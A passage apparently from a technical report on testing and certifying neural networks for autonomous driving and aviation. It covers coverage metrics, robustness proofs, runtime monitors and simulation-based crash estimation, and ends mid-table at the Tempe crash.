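In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) run the tests with one or two changes and use the results to predict the results of the rest. If the changes acted independently, the accuracies under each change could simply be multiplied. Accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three separate changes would then give a predicted accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under all three.

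This formula works only if the model is almost perfect on unchanged images, because it counts the model's ordinary errors again for every change. One of the tested models, an object detector for driving scenes, had an accuracy of 82.2%. Two changes with no effect would leave it at 82.2%, but the formula predicts 67.6%. Dividing the prediction by the original accuracy once for each change after the first corrects this.

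TestifAI can replace the formula with a random forest, a standard prediction method that averages many decision trees, trained on the results for single changes and pairs. In tests on four image tasks and one language task, Arif and colleagues report an error of less than 7% in the predicted average accuracy, with 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model under test.

The predictions were less reliable for the combinations that matter most. When all three changes were at medium strength or above, the error in the predicted average reached 10.9 percentage points on one task. The paper defines error as predicted minus actual accuracy, which makes a positive error an overestimate, but it describes a positive error as an underestimate. An assessor needs to know which is right, because only an overestimate hides a weakness.

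With errors this large, the predictions cannot support a target such as 10⁻⁴. They are accurate enough to choose which combinations to test directly, and those tests need no new labels if the images remain valid.

However, combining changes makes validity harder to judge. Arif and colleagues show two altered versions of one driving scene with the same total strength of change, but consider one probably valid and the other probably not. They also tried an automatic measure of realism, but images with equal scores could be recognisable or unrecognisable. The limits from Hu and colleagues do not solve this either, because their participants saw one change at a time. A person who can recognise a car through frost or through noise may not recognise it through both, so the tester has to show people the combined images as well.

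## Judging claims of test coverage and formal proof

The tests discussed so far count wrong or inconsistent answers. Software engineers also use test coverage, which measures how much of a system the tests have exercised, and formal proof, which establishes that no input in a defined set breaks a stated rule. Developers now offer both for neural networks, but coverage scores have turned out to be weak evidence, and most proofs concern something much narrower than the hazard.

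### Why running every line shows little

Code coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Tests can't reveal a fault in a branch they never enter, but the coverage report shows the developer which branches were missed. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes a stricter criterion in the avionics software standard DO-178C, called modified condition/decision coverage. For the rule "brake if the object is close and approaching", the tests must include a case where distance alone decides the outcome and one where direction alone does.

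A programmer writes each branch of a program for a reason, so code coverage shows which of those decisions have been tested, although full coverage does not prove that the program is correct. The code of a neural network mostly multiplies and adds, and it runs the same lines for every image. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports that a single random input achieved 100% code coverage in most of the systems examined. Code coverage does not measure the network's parameters, which hold what it has learned.

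### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, which combines its inputs into one number and passes it on. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for some test input x) / (number of neurons)

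Here is a network with four neurons and two test images, with outputs scaled to between 0 and 1:

| Neuron | Output for image A | Output for image B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.2, image A covers neurons 1 and 2, so coverage is 50%. Image B adds neuron 3, which raises coverage to 75%. With a threshold of 0.75, the same two images cover only 25%. The threshold matters just as much in real networks. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran sets of 100 images through eight networks in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* and found that average coverage was 85.6% at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75.

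Neuron coverage does not depend on whether the network's answers were right. It also counts each neuron separately, although many errors depend on combinations of neurons. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that mistakes a clown for a car because the neurons for "nose" and "red" are active together. Testing the network on an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons without revealing that error.

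DeepXplore searched for images that activated previously inactive neurons and also made several similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One steering network correctly turned left on one image, but turned right into a guardrail on a slightly darker copy. These errors are real, but they are not evidence that neuron coverage helped find them, because the tool also searched directly for disagreement.

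Surprise adequacy compares the neuron outputs for a test input with those for the training data. The idea, as *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) summarises it, is that a good test set should contain inputs that are surprising relative to the training data. To turn surprise into a coverage score, the tester sets an upper limit, divides the range below it into equal buckets, and calculates the percentage of buckets that contain at least one test. If the range is 0 to 10 and four tests score 0.4, 0.7, 3.2 and 8.1, coverage is 30% with ten buckets and 60% with five.

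### What the experiments found

Most experiments on coverage use adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets them wrong, although a person would hardly notice the change. Programs that search for these inputs are called attacks.

Harel-Canada and colleagues took two standard attacks and added a reward for spreading activity more evenly across the neurons, which raised coverage. They varied the size of the reward and other settings to produce 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, for networks that read digits, recognise objects or steer a car. They then checked whether test sets with higher coverage were better in three ways.

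| Desired quality | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More errors found | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| More natural images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Model's answers spread evenly across the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

As the weight on the reward for neuron coverage rose from zero to its maximum, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Some of this fall was to be expected, because a search with two goals will usually do worse at the first. The correlations between coverage and errors found mostly average close to zero, and both of the strong positive ones come from the same digit-reading network. The experiment is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal when generating tests, but weaker evidence about test sets that a developer collects on the road.

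*DeepXplore* and its successors reported many errors from high-coverage tests. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the tools found those errors because they were searching for adversarial examples. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) counts 19 empirical studies of coverage up to May 2025 and describes the evidence linking coverage to model quality as generally discouraging.

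Supporters of coverage have responded with better measures. In one study in the survey, surprise coverage rose with the share of adversarial examples in test sets of equal size, while measures based on neuron outputs did not. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues introduced Neural Coverage (NLC), which needs no threshold because it measures how widely neurons' outputs vary, separately and together.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, found that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. Suppose a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, giving a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, and the coverage score falls with it. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled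 the same ImageNet test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer cannot tell when to stop testing.

Kim and colleagues also argue that researchers have judged coverage by the wrong standard, because a test set made up only of rare failures may find many faults while covering little of what the model normally does. They expect coverage to rise with the variety of the tests, but not always, since a varied test set may still miss most ordinary cases. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) examined how coverage relates to errors and variety in language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Coverage tracked the variety of the test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and the variety of their categories in 30. But inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise.

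A developer can use neuron coverage to notice that a new batch of test images largely repeats the old one. But a figure such as "95% neuron coverage" in a safety document gives an assessor no information about the error rate, and it doesn't reduce the number of test cases needed to support a target error rate.

### Covering the operating domain

Testers can also measure coverage of the operating domain by recording which combinations of weather, light and road type the tests include. An engineer can immediately see which combinations are missing, and retraining the model does not change the coverage. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that testing gives more assurance when developers combine measures that depend on the network with measures that don't.

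As with subgroups, the difficulty is the number of combinations:

| Factor | Values | Combinations so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weather | 6 | 6 |
| Light | 4 | 24 |
| Road type | 5 | 120 |
| Road surface | 4 | 480 |
| Traffic density | 3 | 1,440 |
| Type of road user | 6 | 8,640 |
| Distance | 5 | 43,200 |

Ruling out a 1% error rate in one combination takes 299 error-free cases, so testing the first 120 combinations takes 35,880 cases and testing all 43,200 takes 12.9 million.

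Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests needed by requiring only that every pair of values, such as fog and cobblestones, appears together in at least one test. The seven factors above have 463 such pairs, and 50 well-chosen scenes can include them all. But those 50 scenes can include at most 1,750 of the 3,579 three-way combinations, so a failure that requires fog, cobblestones and a cyclist together could easily go unnoticed. Testing each pair in a single scene also reveals only gross failures and cannot show that the pair's error rate is low.

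A test set with full domain coverage can still miss important cases if the list of factors is incomplete. The table above has no row for posture, so a test set could cover all 43,200 combinations without including a person lying in the road. Some researchers let a second network learn the factors from the images. Kim and colleagues report that one such measure, Input Domain Coverage, correlates strongly with finding faults. However, an engineer may not be able to tell what a learned factor represents or whether it matters to the hazard.

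### What a robustness proof states

A failed attack does not prove that a model has no adversarial examples. Projected gradient descent, a common attack, calculates how each pixel affects the model's loss, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds a limit ε, and repeats. If it fails, a different attack, or the same one from a different starting point, may still succeed.

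A proof of local robustness rules out every adversarial example within the limit. For a model f and an image x, it establishes that:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε

Pixel values usually have 256 brightness levels, so an ε of 1/255 allows each value to change by at most one level up or down. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images fall within this limit. Nobody can test them all, so a proof has to cover them as a set.

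### A proof by hand

Suppose a toy detector has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂

It reports a pedestrian if the score is above 0.5. For the image (0.5, 0.4), h₁ is 0.9 and h₂ is 0.1, so the score is 0.8 and the detector reports one. To find out whether it would still do so if each pixel changed by up to 0.1, interval bounds track the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

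1. x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and so does h₁.
3. x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.3. The neuron replaces negative values with 0, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3.
4. The score is at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and at most 1.1 − 0 = 1.1.

The proof fails because 0.4 is below 0.5, but the bound is too pessimistic. For h₁ to be as low as 0.7, x₁ has to be 0.4, and for h₂ to be as high as 0.3, x₁ has to be 0.6, so no image can produce both values.

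An exact solver avoids this by splitting the problem into cases wherever a neuron could be on or off. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the score equals 2x₂, which is at least 0.6. If x₁ is smaller, h₂ is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.8 because both pixels are then at least 0.4. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.6, and the detector is robust. If ε were 0.2, the solver would return a counterexample such as (0.5, 0.2), which scores only 0.4.

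A relaxation is a compromise between the two methods. It replaces the bend in the neuron's output with a straight line that is never below it, here h₂ ≤ 0.75 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1). The score is then at least 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.075. This bound is lowest, at 0.55, when both pixels have their lowest values, so the relaxation proves robustness without splitting.

| Method | Guaranteed lowest score | Proves robustness? |
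| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval bounds | 0.40 | No |
| Linear relaxation | 0.55 | Yes |
| Exact solution | 0.60 | Yes |

In the worst case, each neuron that could be on or off doubles the number of cases, so 300 such neurons would produce about 10⁹⁰ cases. Modern tools therefore start with a relaxation, split into cases only where the relaxation fails to prove the property, and drop each case once they have proved it.

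### How large a network the tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on 30 sets of problems. A year earlier, 8 teams had competed on 25 sets, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN, which combines relaxations with splitting, won in 2026. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second.

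The networks varied greatly in size:

| Networks | Parameters | Input values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 150,528 |

VGG-16's 138 million parameters make the verification tools look more capable than they are, because some of its 18 problems change only a single pixel. The difficulty of a proof depends on how many inputs may vary and by how much, as well as on the size of the network. The transformers had only two or three layers and were about 60% accurate on ordinary images.

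Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a tool has proved robustness. Konstantin Kaulen contributed some of the hardest problems, based on classifiers trained to be easier to certify. These are results for four of them, with up to 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
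| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wide network appears less robust than the normal one, but the solver ran out of time on more of its images. If both networks were robust on all their undecided images, the wide one would reach 74.6% and the normal one 72.6%, so these results don't show which is more robust.

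Certified accuracy is also a test-set statistic. Each proof covers one image and its close neighbours. To estimate what share of new images will be equally robust, a developer needs the same sampling assumptions and confidence bounds as for ordinary accuracy. A certified accuracy of 66% is far below any target in this field, since it leaves more than a third of images without a guarantee.

Tools for verifying neural networks can be wrong. A competition for these tools awards 10 points for a correct result, deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and includes problems with hidden counterexamples to catch faulty tools. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step, which can change the answer in close cases. An assessor should ask which version of the network the developer verified, and whether the proof accounts for rounding on the vehicle's hardware.

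### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can be applied to much larger networks because it never looks inside them. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and that answer would win at least a share p of all noisy copies (with p above one half), the majority answer cannot change for any alteration smaller than:

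R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The size of an alteration here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is 0.58 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, would move each value by about 0.0015, or less than half a brightness level.

The guarantee holds only at a stated confidence level, because the developer estimates p from a sample of noisy copies. It covers the majority vote and not the original network, so the vehicle has to run the model many times for every image to keep the guarantee.

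### A property worth proving

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The 45 networks in the benchmark each have 300 neurons and take five numbers describing the encounter, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. Each network scores five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

Because the inputs are physical quantities, an engineer can write requirements in terms of them. Under one of the ten standard properties, the network must not advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one. The engineer expresses this as a range for each of the five inputs and a condition on the scores, and a proof covers every encounter in those ranges, including untested ones. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. Early attempts took between seconds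 and days per problem, and some never finished, while the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) is a worked example of such proofs in commercial software.

Solvers can also prove some metamorphic relations. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component, and required that the estimate move in the right direction when certain sensor readings shift by 5% to 20%. Metamorphic testing would check this on a sample of input pairs, but a proof covers every shift in the range around a given reading.

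Even a complete set of ACAS Xu proofs relies on the five input values being correct. If the sensors misreport the other aircraft's position, the network may give advice that is right for the reported position but not for the actual one.

### What pixel proofs leave out

A camera network's inputs are pixels, not variables called "distance" or "pedestrian". The National Academies committee asks how anyone would specify that there is a car in an image, and *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a US research workshop report, explains that such properties typically have no analytical form. If engineers could define a pedestrian exactly in pixels, they could program the detector from that definition instead of training a network.

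Developers therefore prove local robustness instead, because they can state it without defining a pedestrian. But like many metamorphic relations, local robustness only requires the answer to stay the same. If a detector misses a pedestrian in a photograph, a proof may guarantee that it also misses the pedestrian in every nearly identical photograph.

The changes are also much smaller than those on a real road. If a cloud dims a pixel from level 200 to level 180, the change is 20/255, well above the largest ε in the certified results above. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white at the edge of an object. The workshop report notes that the limits used in most robustness research do not represent rain or fog either.

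Some of the competition's problems replace pixel limits with physical changes. MetaRoom, a set of indoor scenes, is used to check whether a classifier's output stays the same when the camera moves, but the movements are only around a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark attaches an image generator to the front of the network. The generator produces a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the solver checks whether the network's estimate of that distance stays within a set range. This is much closer to a safety requirement, and the problem has only five inputs. However, the proof covers only scenes the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover fog if the generator never produces a vehicle in fog. The developer also has to show by testing that the generated images match real camera images.

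## Adding safeguards and testing the whole system

No test or proof described so far shows that a camera network comes close to a target such as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Engineers therefore surround the model with components that detect its errors or make them harmless, so that the model can err more often without making the system unsafe. The safety claim then also needs evidence of how well those components work.

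### One part acts, one checks, one takes over

*Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) describes a common arrangement for cars. A nominal channel drives the car, a health monitor checks whether the car is working properly, and a safety channel brings the car to a safe state if it is not working properly. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) recommended similar "safety cages" to the car industry, along with simulated tests of the whole system.

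The right safe state depends on the vehicle. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, list three options: stop, switch to a backup (preferably a simpler one without AI), or continue more cautiously, for example at a lower speed. According to *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020), finding a safe place to stop could take several minutes, and something has to drive the car until then.

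Aviation has used this design for decades. If a function needs the strictest development level, A, current practice can allow level C for the complex part, provided that the monitor and backup meet level A. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) examine what this would require if the complex part were a neural network. The monitor would have to detect every failure condition of the network under all operating conditions, which they doubt anyone can achieve. It would also have to keep working through any failure of the network, which they consider achievable in principle.

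A monitor is easy to verify when it checks something simple, such as whether a speed is within limits. A monitor for a pedestrian detector would have to determine whether a pedestrian is there, which is the problem the network was meant to solve. Some safeguards avoid this by making errors less harmful. One method that Fenn and colleagues discuss enlarges every box a detector draws by a factor that mathematically guarantees the box will contain the whole object. This doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian, because there is no box to enlarge.

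### What a monitor does to the failure rate

Suppose a model fails on one demand in 100. If a monitor catches 99% of those failures and the backup always works, 10⁻² × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ of demands still end in a hazard. If it catches only 90%, the rate is 10⁻³. A fuller calculation includes the backup and false alarms:

hazard rate = f(1 − c) + f·c·b + (1 − f)·a·h

Here f is the model's failure rate, c is the share of failures that the monitor catches, and b is the probability that the backup then fails. The monitor's false-alarm rate on good outputs is a, and h is the probability that an unnecessary intervention is hazardous, for example because a car brakes for no reason and another car hits it from behind.

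| Design, with a model that fails on 1% of demands | Hazards per demand |
| --- | --- |
| No monitor | 10⁻² |
| Monitor catches 90% | 10⁻³ |
| Monitor catches 99% | 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, but the backup fails one time in 100 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Monitor catches 99%, except that 5% of failures have a cause that also blinds it | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Monitor catches 99%, with 10% false alarms, 1 in 100 of them hazardous | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |

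One such common cause is mud on a camera that the model and the monitor share. In the last row, the false alarms do ten times as much harm as the failures the monitor misses, so the 99% monitor is slightly worse than a 90% monitor without false alarms.

The monitor saves a great deal of testing if engineers can verify it by conventional means. Showing that the model's failure rate is below 10⁻² takes 299 error-free cases, whereas showing a rate below 10⁻⁴ takes 29,956. But if testers have to verify the monitor on the model's failures, they need 299 failures, all of them caught, to show that it catches 99%. A model that fails on 1% of demands takes about 29,900 demands to produce that many, which cancels the saving. Testers can provoke failures deliberately, with fog or broken sensors, but then they have to argue that the monitor does equally well on the failures that occur in use.

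The same arithmetic applies to redundant sensors. If a camera and a radar each miss 1% of obstacles independently, both miss the same obstacle 0.01% of the time. But suppose heavy rain falls 1% of the time, and each sensor misses 30% of obstacles in heavy rain and 0.7% otherwise. Each still misses about 1% overall, but both miss the same obstacle with probability 0.01 × 0.3² + 0.99 × 0.007², or about 0.095%. This is nearly ten times the earlier rate, even though the sensors' misses are independent within each kind of weather.

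Different types of sensor help because the same weather affects them differently. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, expect that an aircraft landing by camera in poor visibility would need both visible-light and infrared sensors, since neither type alone sees through snow, fog and heavy rain. Designers can also duplicate the whole driving system. In simulated cases where one system detected an object late, *The Safety Shell* (2023) found that a design with two driving channels and an escape path was safer than the comparison design. The two-channel design still relies on a sufficiently capable fallback planner.

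### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

When tested, monitors have performed much worse than the 90% and 99% in these examples. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three kinds of monitor on a small network that finds the runway in landing images. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operating domain. The second flags unfamiliar images based on their brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are). The third compares the network's internal values with those from correct detections.

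They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways and counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it badly or reported a false one. The last three columns below follow from their results:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Good images rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
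| Network's internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues correctly report that the three monitors together catch about half of the errors. But the monitors also reject 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would catch 41% of the errors. The error rate on the images they accept is almost as high as it was without the monitors. The first two monitors do hardly better than chance on the images tested. The operating-domain check still has a purpose, because the developer makes no safety claim outside that domain.

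The detector of unfamiliar images does better on damaged ones, but it is erratic. With light random noise, it rejected 99.8% of the images, although the network was right on 68% of them. With a medium frosted blur, it caught only 16% of the network's errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

Unfamiliar objects, like X-rays from a badly adjusted machine, can go undetected because a network discards differences that its training task did not require. The National Academies committee adds that engineers can test a detector on objects they kept out of training, but they cannot check before deployment whether those objects resemble the unexpected ones the system will encounter.

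Monitors of the operating domain have a similar weakness if their limits come from data. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) compute a parking system's confidence from conditions such as fog, light and speed, and use software to refine the limits from simulated runs. One resulting rule allows driving above 56.64 km/h in heavy rain if the fog value is at most 2,615, and another forbids it at higher values. Their table of units gives fog as visibility in metres. If fog is measured that way, the rules allow this speed when visibility is poor and forbid it when visibility is better. An engineer should review every limit that a program has learned.

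### Uncertainty thresholds and missed objects

A simpler safeguard is to act on the model's answer only when the model's confidence score exceeds a threshold. Raw confidence scores are often too high, so developers may run several networks and check whether they agree, or run one network repeatedly with random neurons switched off and measure how much its answers vary. Forsberg and colleagues describe a comparison in which all such methods did better than raw scores, but those that rejected more wrong answers also rejected more right ones.

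Confidence is a poor guide to missed objects, because an undetected object has no score. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) showed this with a LiDAR detector on nuScenes. The detector missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the car in 15.25% of 6,019 test frames. A monitor that used the detector's highest confidence score to flag these frames had an AUROC of 0.436, worse than guessing, probably because crowded frames contain both more misses and more high-confidence detections.

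Their own monitor summarises the detector's internal values over four frames and reached 0.704. The last two columns are calculated from their figures:

| Frames with a miss that the monitor flags | Good frames it also flags | Frames left to drive on | Of those, frames with a miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 23.9% | 72% | 10.6% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 45% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 32% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 21% | 3.6% |

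At 99%, every version of the monitor flagged 92% to 95% of good frames, so a car that braked at each flag would brake almost constantly. Yatbaz and colleagues reasonably present the monitor as a lightweight warning signal, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

Training a monitor specifically on missed people works better, at least on familiar images. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) compare the internal values of a camera-based detector with those of a large general-purpose vision network, and treat disagreement as a sign of a missed person. They set the monitor's threshold to reject 5% of good images.

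| Images | People detected, all images | People detected, accepted images | Reduction in miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 56.6% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 15.6% |
| Average of six unfamiliar kinds, including bad weather | 29.1% | 34.2% | 7.2% |

Three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs reached only 65.1% to 65.5% on the familiar photographs, because the person detector often misses people in ordinary scenes. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, but its table gives 34.2% for unfamiliar ones. In the familiar images that the monitor accepts, the person detector still misses 15.5% of the people.

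A monitor may not need access to the network's internal values. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) reports that a monitor reading only the car's state, the driving command and the planned path predicted planning failures with an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.868 for one that read the planner's internal values. This helps assessors, because inputs and outputs are easier to log and check than internal values.

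### Monitors that check written rules

Yang and Wang's monitor checks a rule, written by engineers, that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres must keep a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult simulated drives, the detector failed in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures, or 93.5%. It raised no false alarms in 100 normal drives.

These are the best results of any monitor discussed here, but Yang and Wang defined a failure as a breach of the same rule that the monitor checks. The 93.5% therefore mostly shows that the monitor applies its rule correctly. In the two failures the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applies only to objects classified as pedestrians, so the monitor would also miss a pedestrian that the detector failed to detect.

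The samples are also small. The monitor missed two of 31 failures, so at 95% confidence it could be missing up to 19%. Yang and Wang put the upper limit on false alarms at 3.6% of normal drives. If each drive lasted a minute, that limit would allow about two unnecessary interventions an hour.

### Testing a model that drives

Testing each part separately can't show how the parts behave together. In a fixed test set, the model's answer to one image has no effect on the next. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a real or simulated vehicle, and each error changes what the camera sees next. Suppose one model always steers a car 1° too far left, and another alternates between 1° too far left and 1° too far right. The average size of their errors on recorded images is the same. At 15 metres per second, the first car is 1.3 metres off course after five seconds, while the second stays in its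 lane.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared many networks' prediction error on recorded data with how well they drove in a simulator. Prediction error did not necessarily correlate with driving quality, and two networks with the same error could drive very differently. Choosing better test data and a better metric strengthened the correlation considerably.

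Haq, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, found that closed-loop simulator tests of networks that steer a car revealed many safety violations that tests on recorded data missed. Large errors on recorded data, however, always led to severe violations in the simulator. Results on a fixed test set are therefore good grounds for rejecting a model but weak grounds for accepting one.

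A newer comparison covers eight driving methods. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) correlated their scores on recorded drives with their overall driving score in a simulator:

| Score on recorded drives | Correlation with simulated driving |
| --- | --- |
| Distance between planned and recorded path | −0.36 |
| Avoiding collisions | 0.45 |
| Progress along the route | 0.83 |
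| Combined score for safety and progress | 0.90 |

Lower path error is better, so if it were a useful metric, it would have a strong negative correlation with driving quality. The paper's claim that the two are "uncorrelated" is too strong. With only eight methods, the measured correlation of −0.36 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.5. The result for the combined score is firmer, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.98, so some metrics on recorded data are informative.

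The collision score did poorly because most methods scored close to the maximum, so it barely distinguished them, as with the blood-cell models. The simulator's driving score also includes route completion, so even a correlation of 0.90 with it does not measure correlation with the crash rate.

What a team measures also matters. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) converts a network's steering and pedal commands into the path the car would follow. Errors in that path tracked success in closed-loop driving more closely than errors in the individual commands did. The National Academies committee nevertheless calls methods for evaluating whole systems with machine-learning components "largely a green field".

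### Making rare crashes common in simulation

A simulator that copies ordinary traffic spends nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Accelerated testing makes dangerous situations more frequent, then corrects for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) Σ 1(crash in run i) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is what the other road users do in run i, p(xᵢ) is the probability of that behaviour in ordinary traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the accelerated test. The ratio p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) is the weight of run i.

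Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the tested car crashes in 2% of those cases. The true crash rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per trip, so ordinary simulation would need about five million trips to produce ten crashes. If the test includes a cut-in on half the trips, 1,000 trips produce about ten crashes. Each crash is weighted by the cut-in's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is then 10 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁶, which matches the true rate and takes 5,000 times fewer trips.

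Real traffic has too many possible manoeuvres for engineers to choose the dangerous ones by hand. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to choose them. The researchers started from recorded traffic and trained the drivers only on moments that could affect safety. They then tested a real automated car, surrounded by simulated vehicles, on a highway track and an urban track, and report that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

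The reweighting corrects only for the frequencies that the testers changed on purpose. If dangerous cut-ins happen on one trip in 2,000 instead of the assumed one in 10,000, the estimate is five times too low however many trips the computer runs. If the simulator never produces a person lying in the road, that hazard adds nothing to the estimate. The estimate is also poor if the test rarely samples a type of crash that is common on real roads. When such a crash occurs in the test, its weight is very large, and most of the estimate may depend on that one run. An assessor should ask for the largest weights as well as the estimated rate.

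For a vision system, the biggest gap is perception. The surrounding vehicles in Feng and colleagues' experiment existed only in software, so the car's real cameras could not capture them. The experiment is good evidence of how the car responds to vehicles it knows about, but it provides little evidence of how often the car would fail to see one. To test for those failures, the simulation needs realistic images or a statistical model of the detector's errors, including the tendency of misses to cluster.

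### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (2019), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructs what the software did next.

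| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
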